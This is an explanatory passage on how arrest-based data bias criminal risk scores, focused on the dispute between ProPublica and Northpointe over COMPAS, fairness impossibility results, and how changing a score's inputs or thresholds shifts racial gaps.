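Police have less choice about whom to pursue for violence, because a victim often reports the crime and describes the offender. Some criminologists have therefore treated violent arrests as a nearly unbiased measure of violent offending, and researchers have tested risk tools against them for that reason. Fogliato and colleagues, summarising the case for this view, also cite evidence that victims' descriptions of offenders roughly match the racial make-up of arrestees, and earlier studies which found that police arrested Black offenders at lower rates than White ones.

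Arrest records for nonfatal violent crime roughly match victims' descriptions of offenders, which is important evidence about how well arrests measure crime. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), a brief from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, reports that Black people made up 13% of the population and 33% of the people arrested for these crimes. In a national survey in 2018, victims described 29% of violent offenders as Black. Per head, police arrested Black people about 3.3 times as often as everyone else, while victims identified them as offenders about 2.7 times as often. On these figures, a difference in the chance of arrest would account for a factor of only about 1.2.

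The calculation is rough because it relies on victims' impressions and assumes that the survey and the arrest data cover the same crimes. Still, it suggests that policing alone doesn't create the racial gap in violent arrests, though it can't show why offending rates differ.

A rough match in the national totals can also hide large differences between places and offences. Fogliato and colleagues examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The table shows how often these incidents led to an arrest.

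| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders | Average gap within states, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% | 2 |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 |

The rates were similar for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, police arrested White offenders more often, the reverse of the pattern for drugs.

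Much of the gap comes from differences between jurisdictions. In Memphis, Tennessee, 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26% of the incidents led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of the offenders were Black, and the arrest rate was 54%. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but combining the two areas produces a 15-point gap.

Detroit has a similar effect on the figures for Michigan. Police there made an arrest in 20% of simple assaults, compared with 43% in the rest of the state, and the city had 36% of Michigan's incidents with a Black offender but 2% of those with a White offender. Even if race made no difference to arrests inside or outside Detroit, the statewide arrest rates would be about 35% for Black offenders and 43% for White offenders. This difference accounts for about 8 points of Michigan's 14-point gap.

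Some of the gap remained within individual police agencies. Fogliato and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of race with a statistical model that included details of each incident, but their estimate varied with the sample. When the victim was White, White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested, but this association was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. The researchers therefore warn against reporting a single "effect" of race.

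The low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders have two possible explanations. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents may cooperate less because years of over-policing have made them distrust the police. Most of these crimes involve a victim and an offender of the same race, so a low arrest rate for Black offenders may also mean that Black victims get less protection. Differences in record-keeping could also affect these rates, since some agencies may not report incidents that led to no arrest.

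The study covers only crimes that the police knew about, and people reported only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019. An offender's overall chance of arrest is the chance that the crime is reported times the chance that a report leads to an arrest. Across all the offences in the table, police arrested 56% of White offenders and 42% of Black offenders. If, hypothetically, people reported 36% of the crimes by White offenders and 48% of those by Black offenders, the overall chance of arrest would be about 20% for both. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black, which would tend to produce a difference of this kind.

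The type of offence can distort a risk score more than race does. Police made an arrest in roughly a quarter of the rapes but in more than half of the aggravated assaults. A tool trained on violent rearrests would therefore give a lower risk score to a person likely to commit rape than to someone equally likely to commit aggravated assault.

### Scores for people with similar offences

Zilka and colleagues estimated how much unequal chances of arrest affect the scores of real risk assessment tools. They used court records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas, to calculate four scores whose formulas are public. Two came from the Public Safety Assessment, one for any new arrest and one for a new violent arrest. The others were the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument and the Offender Group Reconviction Scale.

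The first of these scores shows how enforcement affects a result. A 30-year-old with no criminal record gets 1 on its six-point scale. A misdemeanour conviction, such as for a minor drug offence, raises this to 2, while a neighbour who committed the same offence without being caught still gets 1.

The researchers first compared Black and White people of the same sex, in the same broad age group and with similar arrest records. They then repeated the comparison using estimated offences instead of arrests. To estimate offences, they divided the number of arrests by the arrest rate for each offence and demographic group, using rates from national surveys of drug use and crime victims. If police make an arrest for 5% of a group's offences, 100 arrests imply 2,000 offences, including 1,900 missing from the records. The researchers distributed the missing offences at random within each group, but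 gave more to people with more arrests for the same crime.

The table shows how much higher Black people scored on average, as a percentage of each score's full range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
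| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

On the six-point scale, the gap grew from about 0.06 points to 0.36. Comparing people by arrests hides most of the gap because a Black person and a White person with the same number of arrests have probably not committed the same number of offences. If police catch a larger share of the Black person's offences, matching on arrests pairs that person with a White person who has offended more.

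The offences in this comparison are partly simulated, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between Black and White people persisted when Zilka and colleagues changed how they distributed the missing offences. The arrest rates came from national surveys, though, and places can differ widely, as Memphis and Nashville do. The comparison also covers only past offences, so it doesn't prove that the tools overestimate how often Black people will offend in future.

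The gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White people stayed at about 1% of the range or less in the main comparison. This result is less reliable because the researchers applied White people's arrest rates to Hispanic people for every offence except drugs and drink-driving. The survey of victims had too few Hispanic respondents to estimate separate rates.

### When a tool predicts any new arrest

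The size and direction of the bias depend on the offence and the place, so a tool that predicts any new arrest combines errors that can point in opposite directions. Suppose that Black and White people offend equally often, that police are twice as likely to arrest Black people for drug offences, and that the arrest rates for robbery are 19% for Black people and 36% for White people, as in the table above. In a county where drug offences make up 80% of White people's arrests and robbery the other 20%, Black people would have about 1.7 times as many arrests as White people. In a county where those shares were reversed, they would have about 0.8 times as many. A developer who applied the same correction in both counties would improve the scores in one and make them worse in the other.

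The same uncertainty affects the COMPAS data from Broward County. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate a gap of 12% to 19% between the recorded recidivism rates of otherwise similar Black and White defendants. They call this gap racial bias and consider biased arrests its likely cause, but they concede that their evidence isn't conclusive. The data record whom police arrested again, so a separate measure of crime in the county would be needed to determine how much of the gap comes from policing and how much from offending.

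## COMPAS and the dispute over unequal error rates

Every defendant in the Broward County data had a score from COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now doing business as equivant, first developed the tool in 1998. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes it as an aid for deciding where to place offenders, how closely to supervise them and what treatment they need. Broward County used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Agencies still use COMPAS. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* describes a recent re-examination of it at a New Mexico jail.

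### How the tool produces a score

Most of the scales in a COMPAS assessment describe needs, such as stable housing or treatment for drug use. Three others each predict an outcome: any new offence, a new violent offence, or failure before trial (missing court or being arrested for a new felony). According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 questions measure needs and do not affect the risk scores. The guide lists 25 items for the general recidivism scale, mainly about criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency.

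The guide also gives the form of the violence score, though not the weights (w):

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with work and education + w₅ × history of breaking supervision rules

Age strongly affects the score. In one of the guide's examples, a 51-year-old man with five earlier arrests for violent or weapons offences, the first at age 33, scores 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and police had first arrested him at 16, he would score 8.

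The software produces these ten-point scores by ranking a person against a group of other offenders, called the norm group. A score of 4 means that about 30% of the norm group looked less risky and 60% looked riskier. Scores from 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A score of 8 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of rearrest. The same person can also get a different score when an agency chooses a different norm group. Wisconsin's corrections department faced this choice, and *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report, compares more than 21,000 of the department's assessments with the national group.

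### What is known of the data behind COMPAS

Northpointe has published little about the training data. According to the guide, the company built the general scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. It built the violence scale on a large sample of people who were on probation or under investigation before sentencing. Its account of the two scales gives no racial breakdown, so readers can't tell whether Black people were under-represented. The main norm group contained 7,381 people assessed in 2004 and 2005 at prisons, jails, and parole and probation offices. This group determines where the ten bands begin and end, but not how much each input counts toward the score.

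Researchers usually use "the COMPAS data" to mean the file that ProPublica assembled on people whom Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014. Northpointe had described the finished scales in its guide before then, so the file is a test set for COMPAS. It becomes training data only when researchers build new models from it, as Ceccon and colleagues did.

The original sample may not have matched the people in Broward County's jail, whatever its racial mix. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp object that Northpointe developed the general and violence scales for people under supervision after their cases had ended, not for defendants awaiting trial. They count this against ProPublica's study, but the county was using the scores on such defendants, so it made sense to test the scores on them. The objection is a better argument against the county's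 use of the tool than against the study.

### What ProPublica found

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and a friend briefly took a child's bicycle and scooter. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a White 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted tools from a Home Depot and received a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

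The pair is weak evidence of racial bias because Borden was also 23 years younger. In the accompanying statistical analysis, Larson and colleagues found that age predicted a higher score better than anything else they examined, including race.

That analysis started with 18,610 people, of whom the county had scored 11,757 before trial. Larson and colleagues matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism but left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing court. Their main error counts cover 7,214 people. They treated a low score as a prediction of no rearrest and a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. The table gives the results for the two largest groups.

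| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the file | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. Among those who were rearrested, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

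Across all races, police rearrested 61% of the people rated medium or high. On the violence scale, only 20% of the people flagged were rearrested for a violent crime. Angwin and colleagues called the scale "remarkably unreliable", which is fair if a flag means that the person will probably be violent. But violent rearrests were rare, and only 8% of the people with low violence scores had one, so flagged people were about two and a half times as likely to be rearrested for a violent crime. The violence scale had a similar racial gap, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for White defendants.

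Larson and colleagues then compared defendants of the same sex and age band who had the same number of earlier offences, charge severity and later rearrest record. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high general score, and 77% more likely to get a medium or high violence score.

COMPAS does not use race as an input, so this gap has to come from facts that the comparison left out or measured roughly. Two defendants with equally long records can differ in drug use or in the age at which police first arrested them. The comparison also used only three age bands, so a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old counted as the same age. The gap shows that the length of defendants' records can't fully explain why Black defendants scored higher.

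### The replies and the case for calibration

Northpointe argued in a 37-page response that COMPAS was unbiased because a higher score predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. The share of flagged people who have the outcome is called the positive predictive value (PPV). Northpointe described the unequal error rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently.

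Flores and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a slightly smaller version of the file, with 5,278 Black and White defendants. They compared rearrest rates within each of the three risk categories.

| COMPAS category | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

They also tested how well the scores rank people. In a randomly chosen pair of defendants, one rearrested and one not, the rearrested defendant had the higher score about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among White defendants (counting ties as half). Adding race to a statistical model that already included the ten-point score, age and sex did not significantly improve its predictions.

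This is good evidence that COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race, with rearrest as the outcome. The largest difference is in the low category, where police rearrested 35% of Black and 29% of White defendants. With about 1,400 people in each group, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But White defendants' scores clustered at the bottom of the scale, so the White defendants in the low category probably included more 1s and fewer 4s. That could produce a gap even if Black and White defendants with the same score had the same rearrest rate.

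COMPAS was not calibrated between the sexes. Larson and colleagues estimated that police rearrested 47.5% of the women it rated high risk, but 61.2% of the men. A judge who assumed that "high risk" meant the same for both would overestimate the women's chance of rearrest. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

ProPublica's critics also objected to its grouping of medium scores with high ones. Flores and colleagues argued that COMPAS sorts people into three levels of risk and never predicts outright that someone will or won't reoffend. Northpointe added that counting medium scores as "higher risk" inflates the false positive rate. It does, but the racial gap remained when Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as higher risk. The false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants. The gap shrank in percentage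 points, but the rate for Black defendants went from about twice the rate for White defendants to nearly three times.

The right cutoff depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. At a ratio of 2.6, the threshold rule for weighing harms means flagging anyone whose risk exceeds about 28%. Police rearrested 31% of defendants with low scores, which is already above that threshold, so someone who accepts those estimates has little reason to prefer the higher cutoff, while someone who thinks wrongful detention is worse will prefer it.

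### ProPublica's answer

ProPublica accepted that more Black defendants would receive high scores if police rearrested more of them, but called this "not the whole story". COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants, while police rearrested 51% and 39%, respectively. Most of its errors about Black defendants were therefore false alarms, while most of its errors about White defendants were missed rearrests.

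Those percentages describe the mistakes correctly, but they don't show that the scores were too high for one group and too low for the other. The number of people with a medium or high score, meaning 5 or more, depends on the norm group, about 60% of whom scored in that range by design. Black defendants in Broward County scored much like the norm group, and White defendants scored lower. The method doesn't make the number of people scored as medium or high risk equal the number rearrested.

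The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the tool might be unbiased from a judge's viewpoint but biased from a defendant's. A judge knows the score and wants to know how likely rearrest is, which makes the PPV the natural measure. A defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know how likely they are to be wrongly flagged, which is the false positive rate. The two measures use many of the same people but divide by different totals. In Broward County, 805 Black defendants had a medium or high score and no new arrest. They made up 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants with such a score and 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants without a new arrest.

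ProPublica mixed up these measures in part of its defence. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, its reporters pointed to the likelihood ratio, which is the share of rearrested people whom the tool flagged divided by the false positive rate. It was 2.23 for White defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. They concluded that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but their own table shows the opposite, 59% against 63%. The likelihood ratio tells how much a flag raises the odds of rearrest, and the final odds also depend on where they started:

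odds of rearrest after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

For Black defendants this gives odds of 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70, or a 63% chance. For White defendants it gives odds of 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45, or 59%. A flag raised the odds more for White defendants, but their odds were lower to begin with.

### Why both sets of figures can be right

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, police rearrest 500. The tool flags 60% of them, or 300. Since those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, it must flag 500 people in all. The other 200 are among the 500 people police don't rearrest, so the false positive rate is 40%.

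In the second group, police rearrest 350 people. The tool flags 210 of them, which means it flags 350 people in all, 140 of them false alarms. The other 650 people in the group have no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 140 out of 650, or 21.5%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in either group, and the tool misses the same share of rearrests in both, yet its false positive rates differ by nearly a factor of two.

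Chouldechova wrote this relationship as a formula, where p is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. People who were flagged and later rearrested make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share of the group who were flagged but not rearrested, and dividing by 1 − p, the share who were not rearrested, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In that case, PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the false negative rates can be equal too.

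Greater accuracy shrinks the gap in percentage points. If the tool in the example had a PPV of 90% and a false negative rate of 10%, the false positive rates would be 10% and 5.4% instead of 40% and 21.5%. But the ratio between them would still be 1.86, because it depends only on the two base rates. Readers therefore can't judge how accurate a tool is from a headline that one group suffers "nearly twice" the rate of false alarms.

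Different base rates account for much but not all of the gap in Broward County. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. In the formula, the base rates alone contribute a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged 72% of the Black defendants whom police rearrested but only 52% of the White ones, which contributes a factor of 1.38. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants reduces the ratio by a factor of 0.85. The formula requires some imbalance between the groups' error rates, but it doesn't determine how that imbalance is divided between false positives and false negatives.

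Chouldechova calculates that if PPV were equal for Black and White defendants, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level would raise their false negative rate to around 70%. The tool would then miss about seven in ten Black defendants who were later rearrested.

The imbalance matters to defendants if courts punish people more harshly for high scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who are not rearrested, the average penalties of two groups then differ by

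(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

If a low score meant no jail and a high score meant 12 months, the Broward error rates would give Black defendants who were not rearrested an average of about 2.6 months more than white defendants who were not rearrested. Chouldechova also applied two hypothetical sentencing rules, based on Pennsylvania's guidelines, to the Broward data. Black defendants would have received longer sentences on average, whether or not they were rearrested, except for the most serious charges, where there were too few cases to tell. Judges do not follow scores this mechanically, but the results show that a score can meet Northpointe's standard and still lead to unequal punishment.

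Black defendants' more serious criminal records explain only part of this difference. Among defendants without a new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for White people. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and severity of charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

### The theorem without a threshold

Flores and colleagues' complaint about forcing COMPAS into two categories does not make the conflict disappear. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that nobody has split into high and low. They considered three conditions:

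- The scores are calibrated in the strict sense, so that among people in either group with a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

No score can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who don't. Strict calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate:

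px + (1 − p)y = p

Moving px to the other side gives (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If x is below 1, then y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). When both groups have the same x and y, the left side is the same for both, so p must be too. The groups can have different values of p only if x equals 1, which makes y equal to 0. That requires perfect prediction, with a score of 1 for everyone who will have the outcome and 0 for everyone else.

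For example, suppose the base rates are 50% and 35%, and people who have the outcome have an average score of 0.6 in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, people who don't have the outcome must average 0.4 in the first group and about 0.215 in the second. A developer could make those two averages equal only by giving up calibration or by letting the averages differ for people who have the outcome.

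COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so the theorem applies to them only after someone converts each score into a rearrest rate. The theorem's two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, don't apply here, because no recidivism tool comes near perfect prediction and the recorded base rates in Broward County are far from equal. But the theorem doesn't show which condition a court should give up. It also doesn't justify every gap in error rates, because a badly built tool can have both unequal error rates and poor calibration.

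### Faults in ProPublica's file

Both sides used the same file, so some of their figures are less accurate than they look. Larson and colleagues checked 400 cases and found that 3.75% were matched to the wrong records, usually because of a misspelled name or a wrong date of birth. ProPublica also acknowledged overlapping time periods for four of the 10,985 people in one analysis of the violence scores, which is too few to matter.

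A larger problem is that the file's two-year rearrest rates are too high. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone the county scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. The file includes these people as recidivists if they had a new arrest, but leaves them out if they did not.

This mistake affects some of the disputed figures much more than others. If, for example, 30% of the rearrested people in each group did not belong in the file, removing them would lower the base rates from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 31% for White defendants. The PPVs would fall from 63% to 54% for Black defendants and from 59% to 50% for White defendants, and ProPublica's overall figure of 61% would become 53%. The false positive rates would not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest. The false negative rates would also stay the same if the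 people removed had the same mix of scores as the other rearrested defendants. ProPublica's main finding about race therefore still holds, as does the rough equality on which Northpointe relies, but the claim that police rearrested 61% of flagged defendants is too high.

The file's race labels, which came from the sheriff's office, are another weak point. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same file to compare Hispanic with non-Hispanic defendants and presented evidence that COMPAS disadvantages Hispanic people. That comparison is less certain than the one between Black and White defendants because Florida agencies misrecord the ethnicity of most Hispanic defendants.

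### COMPAS against untrained people

In January 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people recruited online who had no particular knowledge of criminal justice. Each participant read short descriptions of Broward defendants, including their age, sex, charge and criminal record, and predicted whether police would arrest them again within two years. The participants' pooled answers were right about 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. In *Risk Assessment Software*, a report for Criminal Legal News, Zoukis presented the result as proof that such software is biased and no better than human prediction.

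The descriptions did not mention race, but the participants made the same kind of unequal mistakes. They wrongly flagged about 37% of the Black defendants who had no new arrest, compared with 27% of the White ones. This fits Chouldechova's formula, which applies to both human guesses and software. The unequal error rates therefore don't depend on anything hidden in Northpointe's calculations.

Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula with only two inputs, age and number of earlier convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS. In its reply, equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had no independent sample to check their results on. This objection is reasonable for the two-input formula but has less force against the human predictions. Dressel and Farid built and tested the formula on defendants from one county, while Northpointe had built COMPAS on other people.

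Counting right and wrong answers is also a crude way to compare forecasts, because it treats a 51% risk and a 95% risk as the same prediction. Statistical models trained on the Broward data give better probabilities than the participants did. This may help a court that has to rank defendants, even if the models and the participants are equally accurate at yes-or-no predictions. The participants also read tidy summaries of the relevant facts, so their success is weak evidence of how a judge would do in a short bail hearing.

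### Why more data on Black defendants would not close the gap

Neither Chouldechova's formula nor the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues depends on the number of people in a dataset. A developer with perfect records of a million defendants from each group would face the same conflict if the base rates differed. In the Broward file, Black defendants already outnumbered White defendants by three to two. Ceccon and colleagues trained models on this file after removing most of the disadvantaged group, and the racial gap in false negative rates hardly changed.

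If the original training sample included too few Black people, COMPAS would probably rank Black defendants less accurately than White ones, much as a face recognition model is less accurate on kinds of faces that were rare in its training data. But Flores and colleagues found almost no difference in ranking accuracy. A shortage of Black defendants is therefore a poor explanation for the gap in false positives, though COMPAS could have other faults that more data would reduce.

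All these figures also measure reoffending by rearrest. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 American police solved only 46% of the violent crimes and 19.4% of the property crimes they knew about, so some defendants without a new arrest did reoffend. If police caught Black reoffenders more often than White ones, a given score would overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to White ones, even though the scores were calibrated to arrests. ProPublica and Northpointe could not rule this out, because both relied on the same arrest records.

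## Changing the inputs or thresholds of a risk score

More data on Black defendants would not close the racial gap in COMPAS scores. Developers can still change which facts go into a score, and courts can change the score at which they detain someone. Both changes have drawbacks, and how large these are depends partly on whether one counts crimes or arrests.

### Leaving race out

American risk tools generally leave race out already, but their other inputs carry some of the same information. Criminal history is related to race partly because of policing, neighbourhood because of segregation, and employment because of unequal job prospects. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding race to a risk model trained without it on the Broward County data did not improve the model's predictions.

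Critics disagree about which of the remaining inputs to remove. The legal scholar Sonja Starr accepts criminal history but objects to employment, education and marital history, which have no bearing on how blameworthy a person is. Bernard Harcourt, another legal scholar, objects to criminal history itself because he considers it a stand-in for race.

In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) measured how much each kind of input contributes to the racial gap in scores on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. US federal probation officers use this tool to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. It gives up to 18 points, half of them for criminal history. Among more than 33,000 Black and White people matched by age, sex and type of offence, Black people scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on average, and criminal history accounted for 66% of the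 difference.

With a gap of that size, a person's score is a poor guide to their race. If the two groups were equally large and their scores normally distributed, someone who guessed race from the score alone would be right about 57% of the time. The 66% figure implies that most of the gap would remain if employment and education were dropped, as Starr prefers. Dropping criminal history would remove most of the gap, but also the group of inputs that best predicts rearrest.

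A developer could also measure criminal history differently. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite a study of sentencing guidelines in four jurisdictions, where the racial gap in criminal history scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.29 standard deviations. On another scale, which also predicts reoffending well, the gap was only 0.06.

They conclude that criminal history is a "mediator", a factor through which race is linked to rearrest, rather than a proxy for race. Under their definition, criminal history would be a proxy only if race alone predicted rearrest as well as the two together, and it doesn't. This answers a narrower question than Harcourt's. If police stop Black people more often, Black people will have longer records and higher scores, and criminal history will still be a mediator. The study also tested the tool against later arrests, so bias in arrests could affect both the scores and the test.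 Lowenkamp worked for the office that developed the tool, though he advised against using it for sentencing without further research.

### When another input makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) proved in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that when a model learns from a proxy label, an extra input can improve its predictions of the proxy and worsen its predictions of the true outcome. Developers often give a model every input they have. Nyarko, a legal scholar, summed up their reasoning as "It can't hurt, right?" in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024).

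They explain this with two people who have equal arrest records, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. Suppose each has two earlier arrests. Police in the heavily policed area make an arrest for one offence in five, so two arrests suggest about 10 offences. Police in the other area make an arrest for one in ten, which suggests about 20. Suppose also that people in both areas commit four offences on average over the same period, and that unusually active offenders tend to move halfway back towards that average in the next period. The person in the heavily policed area will then commit about 7 offences in that next period, and the other person about 12. At the same arrest rates, police will arrest the first person 1.4 times on average and the second 1.2 times.

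A model trained on rearrests will therefore correctly predict that the person from the heavily policed area is more likely to be rearrested. If a court reads the score as the risk of committing a crime, it will rank the two people in the wrong order. A model that used only their arrest records would have scored them equally, which is also wrong, but less so.

In general, a developer should leave out an extra input if its correlations with the proxy label and the true outcome have opposite signs among people who are alike on all the inputs already in the model. This rule applies when the prediction is linear in the extra input, which is always the case for an input with only two values, such as "heavily policed" or "not heavily policed".

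The proof compares average squared errors. Let X be the existing inputs, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction that uses the extra input as well. Rearranging the terms of the proof gives

change in squared error = average of [Var(Ŷ | X) − 2 Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)].

The variance measures how much the extra input makes predictions differ among people with the same X. It adds to the error unless those differences follow the true outcome closely enough. If they move opposite to the outcome, the covariance is negative and both terms increase the error.

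The formula also shows that an input can make predictions worse without meeting the sign condition. Suppose that, among otherwise similar people, living in a heavily policed area raises the chance of rearrest by 10 percentage points and the chance of reoffending by 3. Both correlations are positive, but adding the area to the score still makes predictions of reoffending worse, because living there raises the chance of reoffending by less than half as much as it raises the chance of rearrest. If living there raised the chance of reoffending by 6 points, adding the area would improve the predictions.

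But Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved that if the proxy label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, extra inputs do no harm on average and generally help.

They tested the idea on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and the number of earlier arrests to predict rearrest, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real, but nobody had a record of actual reoffending, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a probability of reoffending equal to

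The formula is 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = −1 − age/100 + (earlier arrests)/2 + ρ × (1 if the district is heavily policed, otherwise 0).

The number ρ sets how the district is related to reoffending among people of the same age with the same number of arrests. For a 30-year-old with two earlier arrests, the probability of reoffending is 43% outside the heavily policed districts. Inside them, it is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5. The simpler model ranked people better when ρ was negative, and the model that included the district ranked them better when ρ was far enough above zero.

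Because the researchers chose the value of ρ, the test can't show whether a real tool should include neighbourhood. A developer can calculate how an input is related to rearrest, but has to assume how it is related to crime. The evidence on drug enforcement makes a negative ρ plausible for drug offences. For assault, ρ could be positive, since police in some high-crime cities, such as Memphis, make arrests in a smaller share of cases.

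A medical example in the same study has a direct measure of the true outcome. Hospitals use tools to choose patients for extra care, and these tools often predict medical spending instead of medical need. White patients tend to spend more than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out demographic facts and past spending. For any number of places in the extra-care program, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases. The data were a synthetic copy of real patient records, made to protect privacy, but this is still better evidence than the criminal case because the researchers didn't have to invent the link between the inputs and the true outcome.

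Leaving out inputs can also be a way to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every White defendant. In each racial group, 20% of defendants reoffend. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the records of White defendants and gives them all 20%. If the court detains everyone with a score above 30%, it detains some Black defendants and no White ones. The scores are still calibrated, because Black and White defendants who score 20% reoffend equally often. A developer who drops an input therefore needs a reason to believe that it predicts arrest better than crime.

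### One threshold or several

A court could also keep the score and change the risk threshold for detaining defendants. Suppose it detains White defendants with at least a 10% risk of committing a violent crime, but Black defendants only if their risk is at least 20%. If it instead released a White defendant with an 11% risk and detained a Black defendant with a 19% risk, it would detain the same number of people and prevent 0.08 more violent crimes on average. The court could keep making such swaps until the two thresholds were equal.

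Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that using a single threshold for all defendants prevents as much violent crime as possible for a given number of detentions, and that the best rules under three common definitions of fairness generally need different thresholds for different races. They then used data on 3,377 Black and White defendants from Broward County to estimate how much more violent crime those fairness rules would allow. They set every rule to detain 30% of defendants and measured violent crime by arrests for a violent crime within two years.

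| Fairness constraint | What must be equal across races | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share detained | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | Share detained among people with a similar number of earlier convictions | 10% | 4% |

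Among 1,000 defendants, statistical parity would mean detaining about 51 lower-risk people and releasing 51 higher-risk people in their place. The single threshold has a different drawback, which is that it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of White defendants.

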